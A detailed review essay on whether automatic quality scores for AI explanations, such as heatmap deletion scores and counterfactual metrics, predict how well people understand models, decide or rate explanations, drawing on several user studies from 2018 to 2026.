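A full list of a model's weights and the operations that use them would get full marks for correctness and completeness but be useless to nearly everyone. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) puts the image classifier ResNet at about 50 million weights and 10 billion operations per picture. Reading the weights aloud at one per second would take 19 months.

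A useful explanation has to leave things out, but there is a mathematical limit to how much it can leave out without becoming wrong somewhere. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model, and measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. An explanation simpler than the model must then differ from it on some inputs, because if the two always gave the same output, they would be the same function and equally complex.

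This doesn't establish how many inputs are involved, or whether a user will ever encounter them. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to hold within a limited region. For example, a refused applicant may only need to know what the model does with incomes near their own. Program length is also only a rough guide to what people find easy to understand, since a very short program can be baffling.

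Extra detail probably helps people predict a model up to a point, then probably gets in their way. If so, a score that keeps rising with detail will be positively correlated with user benefit for sparse explanations and negatively correlated with it for dense ones. Two studies could then find opposite correlations without either being wrong. Adding a compactness score doesn't solve this, because the right weighting of the two scores depends on the reader. A method that does best with three features may do worst with thirty, which is a reason to judge methods across the full range from the simplest description to the most detailed, as Gilpin and colleagues recommend.

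### Why two positive correlations don't guarantee a third

If one study finds that a score correlates with understanding, and another finds that understanding correlates with decision quality, it does not follow that the score correlates with decision quality. Safer and Watson (2008) warn against this inference in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*.

Call the score S, understanding U and decision quality D, and rescale each to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If S and U have correlation a, and U and D have correlation b, we can split S and D into a part that goes with U and a remainder:

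S = aU + √(1 − a²) P

D = bU + √(1 − b²) Q

P and Q also have mean 0 and variance 1, and neither correlates with U. With this scaling, the correlation between S and D is the average of S × D. The terms that multiply U by P or Q average out to zero, which leaves

r(S, D) = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) × r(P, Q)

The correlation between P and Q can be anything from −1 to 1. If a and b are both 0.6, the score and decision quality can therefore correlate anywhere from −0.28 (0.36 − 0.64) to 1 (0.36 + 0.64).

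The LessWrong post *when is correlation transitive* proves this bound and shows that its ends are attainable. Two equal correlations guarantee a positive third only if they exceed about 0.71. The post also shows that if we know nothing else about the three variables, we should expect the third correlation to be ab, here 0.36. So the chain is some evidence for a link, but we should expect the link to be weak. If both correlations were 0.3, which is respectable for research on people, the expected third correlation would be 0.09.

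The remainder P is whatever affects the score apart from understanding, and Q is whatever affects decisions apart from understanding. Perhaps high-scoring heatmaps also look more authoritative, which makes people follow wrong advice. P and Q would then be negatively correlated. If their correlation were about −0.56, score and decision quality would be uncorrelated, even though each still had a correlation of 0.6 with understanding.

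*Significance* magazine's *correlation and causation explained* gives a real example, a small baseball dataset in which two correlations are positive (0.53 and 0.29) and the third is negative (−0.10), though one unusual player may be responsible. The bound also assumes that all three correlations describe the same population, so it may not apply to explanations when one study tested students on bird photographs and the other tested doctors.

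The difficulty remains even when causal effects replace correlations. Medical researchers often use a surrogate, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome they care about. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes how a treatment can make the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate on average and the surrogate improves the outcome on average. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) notes that doctors may judge chemotherapy by whether a tumour has progressed after six months, but chemotherapy can also affect survival by damaging the heart or kidneys. Similarly, a new explanation method could raise correctness but also slow people down or make them overconfident.

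*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Applied to a new explanation method, they are:

- With either the old or the new method, people do better with higher-scoring explanations.
- The new method shifts the whole distribution of scores upward.
- Among explanations with the same score, people do at least as well with those from the new method.

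A computer can check only the shift in scores. Checking the other two conditions requires data on people, which the score was supposed to make unnecessary. Those conditions may also stop holding once developers optimise for the score, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

### Necessary, sufficient or graded

"Correctness helps users" can mean at least three things, and different evidence counts against each.

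| Claim | Meaning | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Explanations that misrepresent the model don't help | People do better with an incorrect explanation than with none |
| Sufficient | Correct explanations help | People do no better with a fully correct explanation than with none |
| Graded | Every increase in correctness helps more | An increase in correctness brings no gain, or a loss |

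Using scores to screen out bad methods assumes that methods with low scores rarely help users. Skipping user studies because a method scored well assumes that a high score is enough to ensure that its explanations help. Ranking two methods by a small difference in score assumes that explanations help more as scores rise, at least over that part of the scale.

Correctness is plausibly necessary for helping people predict the model, because an explanation with no information about the model can't teach anyone to predict it. It may not be necessary for helping people make decisions. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Heatmaps of the words that mattered to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with no explanation, and heatmaps of random words raised it by 7. The confidence intervals overlap (7 to 13 and 3 to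 10). Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully or trust the AI more. The gain from random heatmaps is evidence that correctness isn't necessary for this task, and most of the gain from the real ones may not have come from their correctness.

The list of 50 million weights already refutes the general claim that a correct explanation is enough to help a user. Correctness doesn't guarantee success for each person even when the explanation is readable, since many of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted poorly with simple, fully correct heatmaps. Those participants might have done even worse without the heatmaps, but the study had no group without explanations to compare them with.

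The graded claim is the hardest to refute, because a study that finds no significant difference may have been too small. To count against the claim, a study has to rule out any gain large enough to matter, so researchers need to say how large that is. Baer and colleagues set the margin at ten percentage points of accuracy, or two more errors in 20 predictions. With that margin, they could rule out a meaningful loss over one part of the range but not over another. Their results look more like a threshold than a steady slope. If there is a threshold, a higher score may matter a great deal for a poor method and very little for one that is already good, or the reverse, depending on which side of the threshold the methods fall.

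## Studies that compare scores with how well people perform

Four studies of image classifiers between 2021 and 2025 directly tested whether higher-scoring explanations help people more. They calculated scores for several explanation methods and checked whether people performed better with the methods that scored higher. The relations were mostly weak, and in some cases people performed worse with higher-scoring methods. How much this counts against a link between scores and helpfulness depends on what people had to do in each study and on what else differed between the explanations.

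### Tasks that people can solve from the picture alone

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, asked 62 people on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk whether faces looked happy or angry. An explanation method had ranked each photograph's pixels by their importance to a classifier that recognises emotions. Participants first saw only the top 5% of pixels, then 6%, 8% and so on, up to 60% in the tenth step. At each step they answered "happy", "angry" or "I don't know". Everyone saw ten faces with each of three methods, for a total of 300 pictures per person. The methods were the plain gradient, guided backpropagation (a version of the gradient that keeps only positive signals) and layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which passes importance back through the network one layer at a time.

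Biessmann and Refiano computed the functional score, which resembles insertion, by giving the same partly hidden faces to the classifier and measuring how well it still recognised the emotion.

People did best with guided backpropagation, then LRP, then the plain gradient. The gap was widest when about 15% of the pixels were visible and disappeared above 45%, where people recognised the emotion reliably with any method. The methods had no stable order in the classifier's results, since they didn't differ significantly at most steps and the plain gradient sometimes came first.

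The score didn't produce a ranking, and the classifier's low accuracy is a simpler reason for this than the claim in the paper's full title that metrics with and without humans "are not correlated". *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), a longer version of the study, reports that the classifier got only about 59% of 114 test faces right. Always answering "happy" would have got 61%, because 69 of those faces were happy. If a classifier can barely do the task with the whole face visible, its performance on fragments is unlikely to separate good explanations from bad ones.

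The human ranking is also hard to interpret, because participants never had to think about the classifier. They had to recognise a face from fragments, which is easier if the fragments trace the mouth and eyes. Guided backpropagation is good at tracing these features, because its heatmaps look like the output of an edge detector. It may have come first for that reason, whether or not it finds the pixels that the classifier uses.

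The longer version also reports that when the classifier was wrong, people tended to give the same wrong answer as the classifier more often with guided backpropagation. Biessmann and Refiano interpret this as people following the classifier. But the screen showed only the masked face and the answer buttons, not the classifier's answer. People also chose "I don't know" less often with guided backpropagation, so more of their answers could match the classifier's mistakes.

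In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) gave people the more realistic task of deciding whether a classifier's label was right. The 320 lay participants saw a photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. About half saw photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories, and the rest saw photographs of 120 dog breeds. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, half of them because the researchers had subtly altered the photograph to fool the classifier.

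One group got no explanation. Two got heatmaps, one from GradCAM and the other from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that keep the classifier most confident. Another group saw the three most similar training photographs with the label the classifier had chosen. If the classifier had called a bee-eater a lorikeet, they would see three lorikeets and might notice that the colours don't match. The last group got heatmaps from a program that marks the most prominent object in a picture and has no access to the classifier.

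| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct, ImageNet | Correct, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The heatmaps of prominent objects work as a placebo because they don't depend on the classifier, and people did about as well with them as with GradCAM. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs in their natural proportions. On these photographs, people who saw any of the three heatmaps, including the placebo, were 6 to 8 percentage points more accurate than the classifier alone, and people who saw only its confidence were 4 points more accurate. People are therefore probably not benefiting from correctness in this task, so we shouldn't expect a correctness score to predict how well they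 do.

Eleven machine learning researchers also did the ImageNet task. The six who saw similar photographs got 77% right, and the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps got 68%. Their familiarity with heatmaps evidently didn't make GradCAM more helpful than the photographs, though the groups were very small.

### Tasks about the model

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested understanding more directly, with forward simulation. They recruited 1,150 people, of whom about 720 passed their checks and took part in one of three main experiments. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images, and did this three times. Most saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw any during the tests, because a heatmap that revealed the classifier's answer would have looked like a perfect explanation.

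The three tasks represent different uses of explanations. In the first, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and participants could discover this bias. In the second, a classifier distinguished the leaves of two plant families that lay people can't tell apart by shape. The third used two kinds of fox that an ImageNet classifier often confuses, and participants had to work out when it would fail. In the first and third tasks, the classifier was wrong on half of the images shown, so people who just named the animal would predict its answers badly.

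Colin and colleagues define an explanation method's usefulness after K training images as

Utility-K = accuracy of people trained with explanations / accuracy of people trained without

Accuracy here is the share of the classifier's answers that people predict correctly. Each session's ratio is accuracy with explanations divided by accuracy without them, and the overall Utility score is the area under the curve of this ratio over the three sessions. For huskies and wolves, people trained with GradCAM predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the answers correctly, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for people without explanations. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, which average 1.34, so people trained with GradCAM were about a third more accurate.

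| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

(Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes. The placebo marks eye-catching regions without using the classifier.)

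The top three methods in the table significantly improved predictions for huskies and wolves, and the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did the same for leaves. Nothing helped with the foxes. The placebo never helped much, unlike in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, so these gains probably came from what the heatmaps showed about the classifier.

Colin and colleagues then compared Utility with correctness, which they measured as one minus the deletion score. The overall relation was weak and possibly negative, and some of the least useful methods for the dogs and the leaves were among the best on deletion. Low correctness also did not explain why heatmaps failed for the foxes, since they scored about as well there as elsewhere.

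They also measured complexity by how far an image file of the heatmap could be compressed. Simpler heatmaps were clearly more useful for huskies and wolves, but the result for leaves was inconclusive. The best predictor of usefulness was visual similarity, measured by a program that approximates human judgements: heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. A heatmap can show that the classifier uses a fox's ears, but not whether their shape, colour or size matters. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) likewise says that these methods show "where" to look but not "what" to look at.

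That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the strong correlation suggests. The comparison has 18 points (six methods in each of three tasks), and all the fox points have high similarity and low Utility. Anything else that made the foxes difficult would produce much the same pattern.

The methods' usefulness also varied between tasks, which limits how well any single score per method could predict it. Across the six methods, the Utility scores for dogs and for leaves have a correlation of only 0.18. Some of this variation is noise, since the scores for leaves are close together and each is based on about 30 people.

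In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared GradCAM, guided backpropagation and LIME on more kinds of measures. Each of the 166 participants, who had degrees in information or communication technology, used one of the three methods. For each of 12 ImageNet categories, they saw three photographs with heatmaps. They then estimated what share of the category's images the classifier labels correctly, and predicted which of six further photographs it would label correctly. Afterwards they rated their trust and satisfaction.

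| Measure | GradCAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |
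| Share of heatmap inside a human-drawn box (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Entropy (lower is better) | 10.49 | 9.30 | 10.11 |
| Sparseness (lower is better, according to the paper) | 0.428 | 0.808 | 0.556 |
| Sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.910 | 1.673 | 0.901 |

(Monotonicity is the correlation between the heatmap's values and the classifier's probability as pixels are added. Sensitivity is how much the heatmap changes when the image changes slightly.)

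The results depended on the type of measure. Ratings of trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between methods. People estimated the classifier's accuracy best with GradCAM, and they also made significantly better predictions about single photographs with it than with LIME. Guided backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven functional scores. Before collecting data, Kares and colleagues had predicted that guided backpropagation would also do best with people.

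They suggest that guided backpropagation may suit audits, where faithfulness to the model matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. But guided backpropagation failed Adebayo and colleagues' check with randomised weights, so it is a poor basis for an audit even if it gets the best deletion score. The deletion score may not have measured correctness in this comparison, in which case the result is weak evidence about whether correctness helps people.

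### What else differs between methods

Baer and colleagues raise a general objection to the studies by Nguyen, Colin, Kares and their colleagues. Explanation methods differ in appearance, sparsity and complexity as well as correctness, so a difference in people's performance can't be attributed to correctness alone. For example, GradCAM produces smooth blobs, LIME cuts out whole patches, and guided backpropagation draws fine outlines.

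In Kares and colleagues' study, GradCAM and LIME had almost identical deletion scores, 0.1273 and 0.1277, but people's estimates were about three percentage points worse with LIME. Something other than deletion must explain that gap, possibly the way the heatmaps were displayed. The photograph was clearly visible behind the GradCAM heatmaps, faint behind LIME's and absent behind those from guided backpropagation. Kares and colleagues tried to limit the effect of these differences by showing the original photograph above each heatmap, but people still had to match the two pictures mentally.

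Confounding of this kind can hide a real benefit of correctness. Suppose that every extra 10 percentage points of correctness raise people's accuracy by 2 points, and that a readable layout raises it by 5. Compare a grainy heatmap that is 80% correct with a readable one that is 60% correct. The extra correctness adds 4 points to people's accuracy, but the grainy layout takes away 5, so people do 1 point worse with the more correct heatmap. If the more correct heatmap were also the more readable one, the study would exaggerate the benefit of correctness. A study can avoid the problem by varying correctness while keeping everything else the same.

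This objection matters less, however, to a developer choosing between GradCAM and LIME. The developer can't combine the correctness of one with the layout of the other, and only needs to know whether the method with the better score will help users more overall. So these studies are better evidence about using scores to choose a method than about whether correctness helps. Their results on choosing a method are discouraging, though they cover few methods.

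A score can rank three methods in only six ways, so it has a one in six chance of matching the human ranking by luck. Even a perfect match would be weak evidence, and a mismatch could also easily occur by chance. With six methods, as in each of Colin and colleagues' tasks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. Pooling the tasks gives more data points, but it mixes differences between the methods with differences between the tasks and their classifiers.

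Baer and colleagues also point out that the differences in score were often small, because researchers chose popular methods rather than methods that differed in correctness. If people need a large change in correctness to predict better, such a comparison will miss the effect.

A study that uses one version of a score also can't rule out that another version would have predicted people's performance better. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which examines heatmaps for breast scans, notes that perturbation scores depend on both how the image is altered and whether the evaluator tracks the probability of the predicted class or the true one. The choice of class matters whenever the classifier is wrong, as it was on half of Colin and colleagues' dog and fox images. If a wolf is mislabelled as a husky, only the probability of "husky" measures whether the heatmap highlights what caused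 the mistake.

### Comparing heatmaps from the same method

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by comparing heatmaps from a single method, which share a style but have different scores. Nguyen and colleagues did this with 150 correctly labelled photographs from each collection. They correlated the share of people who judged each label correctly with three scores, all based on the heatmap's overlap with a box a person had drawn around the object.

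For GradCAM on ImageNet, the correlations with people's accuracy were 0.22 for intersection over union, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for a score that counts a heatmap as a hit if its bounding box overlaps enough with the human one. For GradCAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both collections, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. Even the highest correlation accounts for less than 5% of the variation in people's accuracy. Many people judged the label correctly even when the heatmap mostly missed the object, presumably because they could see the object themselves.

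The true relation may be stronger than this, because the human results are very noisy. In the ImageNet experiment, 161 people made 30 judgements each, spread over 450 photographs and five conditions, so only about two people judged each photograph with a given explanation. As a result, the measured accuracy for a photograph was usually 0%, 50% or 100%.

We can estimate the effect of this noise by assuming that the true chance of a correct judgement averages 80% and varies between images with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The true variance is then 0.04. The average of two people's judgements has a further random variance of (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.06, so only 40% of the observed variance reflects real differences between images. The noise multiplies a correlation by the square root of that share, or 0.63, so an observed correlation of 0.22 would correspond to a true one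 of about 0.35, which is still modest but no longer negligible. The correlations near zero would stay near zero.

These correlations also cover only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the right answer was always to accept the label. A heatmap that made people more willing to accept any label would raise their accuracy here and lower it on the classifier's mistakes. The scores measure agreement with human boxes, so the results don't directly test correctness.

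Kares and colleagues used a wider range of scores. Within each group, they tested whether people estimated the classifier's accuracy more closely for categories whose heatmaps scored better. The table gives the significant results, and a dash means there was no significant relation.

| Where this score was better, people's error was | GradCAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | – | smaller | smaller |
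| Insertion | – | – | larger |
| Monotonicity | – | larger | – |
| Share inside a human-drawn box | smaller | smaller | – |
| Entropy | larger | smaller | – |
| Sparseness | – | larger | larger |
| Sensitivity | larger | – | larger |

Of the 12 significant relations, five went in the expected direction and seven in the opposite one. Only deletion and overlap with the human box had none in the opposite direction. For guided backpropagation, halving the average deletion score would correspond to estimates about 1.5 percentage points closer to the truth. For GradCAM, having another tenth of the heatmap inside the box would correspond to an improvement of about 1.4 points. These effects are small compared with typical errors of 18 to 21 points, but they are positive results for two widely used scores.

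Some of the counterintuitive results may come from a mistake about whether higher or lower sparseness scores are better. Entropy and sparseness are both supposed to measure compactness, yet they rank the three methods in opposite orders. By the sparseness score, GradCAM's broad blobs would be more compact than the thin outlines of guided backpropagation. The score probably rises with concentration, as the Gini index does, so higher values are better. If so, both "larger" entries for sparseness should read "smaller", seven of the 12 relations go in the expected direction, and guided backpropagation leads on five of the seven scores instead of four.

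The results for sensitivity are harder to explain. People did better when heatmaps changed more in response to small changes in the image. Kares and colleagues suggest that such heatmaps may better show people how the explanation reacts to detail, but each participant saw only one heatmap per photograph and so couldn't have seen it change.

Differences between the categories could also explain all of these relations, including the expected ones. Someone who ignores the heatmaps and always guesses 80% will be exactly right about a category where the classifier's accuracy is 80%, and 40 points off where it is 40%. If heatmaps for the harder category also score worse, the score will appear to predict people's errors even though nobody used the heatmaps. The analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between categories. Each group contributed several hundred estimates, but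 they covered only 12 categories, so the significance tests probably overstate how certain the relations are. With 21 tests, we should also expect about one significant result by chance.

In both studies, however, GradCAM heatmaps for ImageNet photographs were somewhat more helpful when they fell on the labelled object. A plausible explanation in Kares and colleagues' task is that a classifier is more likely to be wrong when it relies on the background instead of the animal, and people can use that to judge its accuracy. But the pattern may also arise because clear photographs of a single large object are easier for the classifier, GradCAM and people.

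### Scores that take the user into account

The scores in these studies depend on the model, the explanation and sometimes a human-drawn box, but not on what people want to find out. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue that this is a basic mismatch. Deletion and insertion test whether a heatmap answers "Why husky?", while people often want to know "Why husky and not another breed?" In Colin and colleagues' fox task, for example, people need to know what separates the two kinds of fox to predict which one the classifier will name, but a heatmap can get a good deletion score just by highlighting the fox.

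The paper proposes four new scores for such questions. One measures how far the probability of class A rises above that of class B as the pixels that a heatmap marks as favouring B over A are removed step by step. Others compare a class with its wider group, such as a sports car with other cars, or one group with another.

Scoring explanations on pairs of classes fits users' questions better, but it hardly changes which methods score best. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the same method ranks first of five on both the new score and ordinary deletion. The only differences are that second and third place are swapped, as are fourth and fifth. The paper includes no experiment with people, so we don't yet know whether the new scores are better at predicting how well people perform.

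*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports a more encouraging result, using a measure that accounts for what people already know. It calculates how much information an AI's advice adds to people's own judgements. The study used existing data from four tasks in which people gave an answer, saw the AI's confidence and then gave a final answer. The calculated value predicted how the reduction in people's errors after advice varied from task to task.

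Here a computed quantity was positively related to measured user benefit, but it applies to the AI's advice, not to explanations of it, and four tasks are few. Calculating it also requires people's initial answers, so it isn't a functional score, though using those answers may be why it worked. Chen and colleagues' argument implies that an explanation's value depends on what its reader already knows, which none of the scores in the four image studies measured.

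## Studies that compare scores with how people rate explanations

Asking people to rate an explanation is easier than testing what they can do with it, and several studies check whether functional scores predict these ratings. If they do, the scores track something that people notice. This would be evidence that the explanations help users only if people also do better with the explanations they rate highly.

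### Ratings of counterfactuals

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactual explanations. The explanations came from three models, one that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, one that estimated obesity levels from people's habits, and one that predicted heart disease. Each explanation was a table comparing the original case with the changed one.

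Each participant saw 12 explanations and answered five questions about each: whether the model's prediction was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. About 24 people rated each explanation. Their answers to the five questions were closely related, so Liedeker and colleagues also averaged them into one quality rating. They compared the ratings with seven scores:

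| Score | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of features changed |
| Proximity | Total size of the changes |
| Closeness | Average distance from the changed case to its nearest training examples |
| Diversity | How independent the changed features are of one another |
| Oracle score | Probability of the new class according to the model, times its probability according to a second model |
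| Trust score | Distance to the nearest examples of any other class, divided by distance to those of the new class |
| Completeness | How much of the importance of the top five features belongs to features that changed |

Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score was significantly correlated with the average rating, at 0.31. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1. The correlations differed between datasets. In the mushroom dataset, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity were negatively correlated with ratings such as satisfaction (−0.38 to −0.64). In the obesity dataset, diversity, trust score and completeness were positively correlated with several ratings (0.37 to 0.52). In the heart disease dataset, no score was significantly related to any rating. Diversity's negative correlations for mushrooms and positive ones for obesity partly explain why its overall correlation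 was near zero.

Each dataset contributed only 25 or 30 explanations, so the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more within a dataset. Liedeker and colleagues argue that this is enough, because a score that could replace human ratings should correlate strongly with them. That seems right, but a score with a correlation of 0.4 might still be useful for discarding bad explanations, and the study could easily have missed a correlation of that size. The researchers also tested 126 correlations within the datasets, so we should expect about six significant results by chance.

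Combining the scores didn't help. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven scores with several kinds of predictive model and tested the predictions on explanations not used in training. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average rating. The mean R² was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, the most successful kind of model, so both typically did worse than guessing the average. When random forests predicted satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, the best combination used three scores and had an R² of 0.33, but the best result of 127 attempts usually overstates how well the combination predicts. Each model was also trained on at most 24 explanations, which is very few for up to seven inputs, so a combination might still work with more data.

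The direction of the correlations is also in some doubt, because participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no") and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. If the ratings weren't reversed, the trust score's positive correlation means that people liked explanations less when their trust scores were better. People would also have preferred more and larger changes in the mushroom explanations, not fewer and smaller ones as Liedeker and colleagues conclude. Either way, no score was consistently related to the ratings.

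All the counterfactuals came from one method, which already looks for small and realistic changes, and the study left out failed attempts. The explanations' average ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.22 on the four-point scale. Scores might predict ratings better if some of the explanations were clearly bad.

### What happens when systems compete on a score

In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) deliberately included some very bad explanations. They studied HotpotQA, a public competition in which systems answer questions from Wikipedia and select the sentences that support the answer. For example, when asked for the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi, a system should select one sentence that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari and another that gives the Kalahari's area.

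The competition scores these explanations by comparing them with sentences that people selected. Precision is the share of the system's sentences that are also in the human selection, recall is the share of the human selection that the system found, and F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A system that finds one of the two sentences that people marked as correct and adds an irrelevant one has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.5. The official ranking uses joint-F1, which also scores the answer. These scores therefore measure agreement with people's labels, not correctness.

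Schuff and colleagues took ten systems from the competition and added five synthetic ones, some of which gave random answers or random sentences. Seventy-five people took part, five per system, and each saw 25 questions. Among other things, they rated whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct and whether it helped them understand how the system found it.

Most of the correlations (Kendall's tau) between scores and ratings were below 0.5, the value at which the score and the ratings put 75% of pairs of systems in the same order. They were this low even though the synthetic systems should have made agreement easy. Schuff and colleagues also cite two earlier studies of written explanations. Kayser and colleagues tested ten scores, and the best had a rank correlation of 0.29 with human ratings. Clinciu and colleagues tested 11, and the best reached 0.39, while two different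 human ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with each other.

Correct answers paired with the human-selected sentences get a perfect joint-F1 by definition, but seven of the competing systems got higher usability ratings. So did a synthetic system that gave the correct answer and presented every sentence from all ten articles as the explanation. With only five raters per system, the exact order is unreliable, but the result suggests that these raters wanted more context than the competition rewards. Joint-F1 was still of some use, since the competing system with the highest score also had the highest usability rating.

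Goodhart's law predicts that a score becomes less informative once people try to maximise it. A team can raise its joint-F1 by imitating how people selected the sentences, even if this doesn't help readers. To test for this, Schuff and colleagues calculated the correlation between joint-F1 and the ratings for systems submitted within the same 12 months, then moved this window forward through about three years of submissions. The correlations fell from moderately positive to low and in some cases negative.

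This is what Goodhart's law predicts, but it is weak evidence. Ten systems over three years average only three or four per window. With four systems there are six pairs, so reversing a single pair changes Kendall's tau by 0.33. Later systems may also have been more alike in quality, which would lower the correlation even if nobody had optimised for the score at the expense of readers.

### A recommender study with a more positive result

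Yao, Wang and Li (2022), in *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems*, report that a functional score does predict ratings. Their explanations had the form "we recommend this film because you watched these three". To score an explanation, they removed the three films from the user's history, retrained the recommender and calculated

CF = highest predicted score of any other film − predicted score of the recommended film

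A higher CF is better, and a positive CF means the system would now recommend something else. For example, if the recommended film now gets 0.6 and the highest-scoring other film gets 0.7, CF is 0.1. CF is similar to deletion but removes training data instead of parts of the input.

The analysis included 384 people, who imagined that they had watched nine films and then saw a recommendation with an explanation. They rated the explanation from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions, such as whether it helped them understand the recommendation, increased their trust or convinced them to watch the film. The high-CF explanation's average rating was 0.40 to 0.63 points higher than the low-CF one's on every dimension. The correlations between CF and the ratings ranged from 0.34 to 0.46.

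These correlations are not much higher than the 0.31 that Liedeker and colleagues found for the trust score. They also come from only 12 explanations, and with so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant. The difference between high and low CF is significant because hundreds of people rated each explanation. But the survey had only one explanation of each kind, apparently each with its own imaginary viewing history, so adding more raters wouldn't show whether the result holds for other films.

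The film study's design also made a difference easier to find. Yao and colleagues picked the sets with the highest and lowest CF from the 84 possible ways to choose three of the nine films, whereas Liedeker and colleagues chose counterfactuals that represented the usual spread of scores. All the explanations in the film study were also the same length, so a preference for shorter or longer explanations couldn't hide the effect of the score.

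Participants could also see whether the films were similar. Films that strongly influence a recommendation probably often resemble the recommended one, and many participants mentioned shared genres when explaining their transparency ratings. A simple measure of genre overlap, which doesn't use the recommender at all, correlated more strongly with these ratings than CF did (0.46 against 0.37). People may therefore have rated how sensible the explanation looked, which happened to correlate with CF. By contrast, someone who reads about a mushroom can't see how far the changed case is from the training data.

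### Plausible and precise self-explanations

Language models can explain their own answers in fluent text, which makes it especially important to know whether plausible explanations are also accurate. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, introduced a test of this called counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will infer that it would also say penguins can fly. Simulation precision is the share of such inferences that match what the model actually answers:

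precision = correct inferences / related questions for which people can infer an answer

Related questions that the explanation doesn't help with are left out. A separate measure, generality, is higher when the remaining questions are more varied. Precision depends on inferences made by people, so it isn't a functional score, but like correctness it falls when an explanation misdescribes the model.

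On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, the leading model at the time. In one case, GPT-4's first answer was that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. Its next answer was that pork belly would not be hard to find. The study didn't include a comparison group who saw only the model's first answer, so these percentages don't measure how much the explanations helped.

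People also rated how plausible each explanation was, based on its factual correctness and logic. The correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.01, although different raters' plausibility judgements had a correlation of 0.39 with each other. Chen, Zhong and colleagues conclude that noisy ratings can't explain the near-zero correlation, and that training models to win human approval may not make their explanations more precise.

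However, the agreement between raters concerns only plausibility, and the precision values are noisy too. Even with a dozen usable questions per explanation, a precision of 80% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The four kinds of explanation differed by only 7 points on average. This noise could hide a modest relation between plausibility and precision, but the data show no sign of a strong one.

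Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) later extended the test to text generation in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. They found that explanations helped people predict a model's news summaries, but that there was much more room for improvement with medical suggestions.

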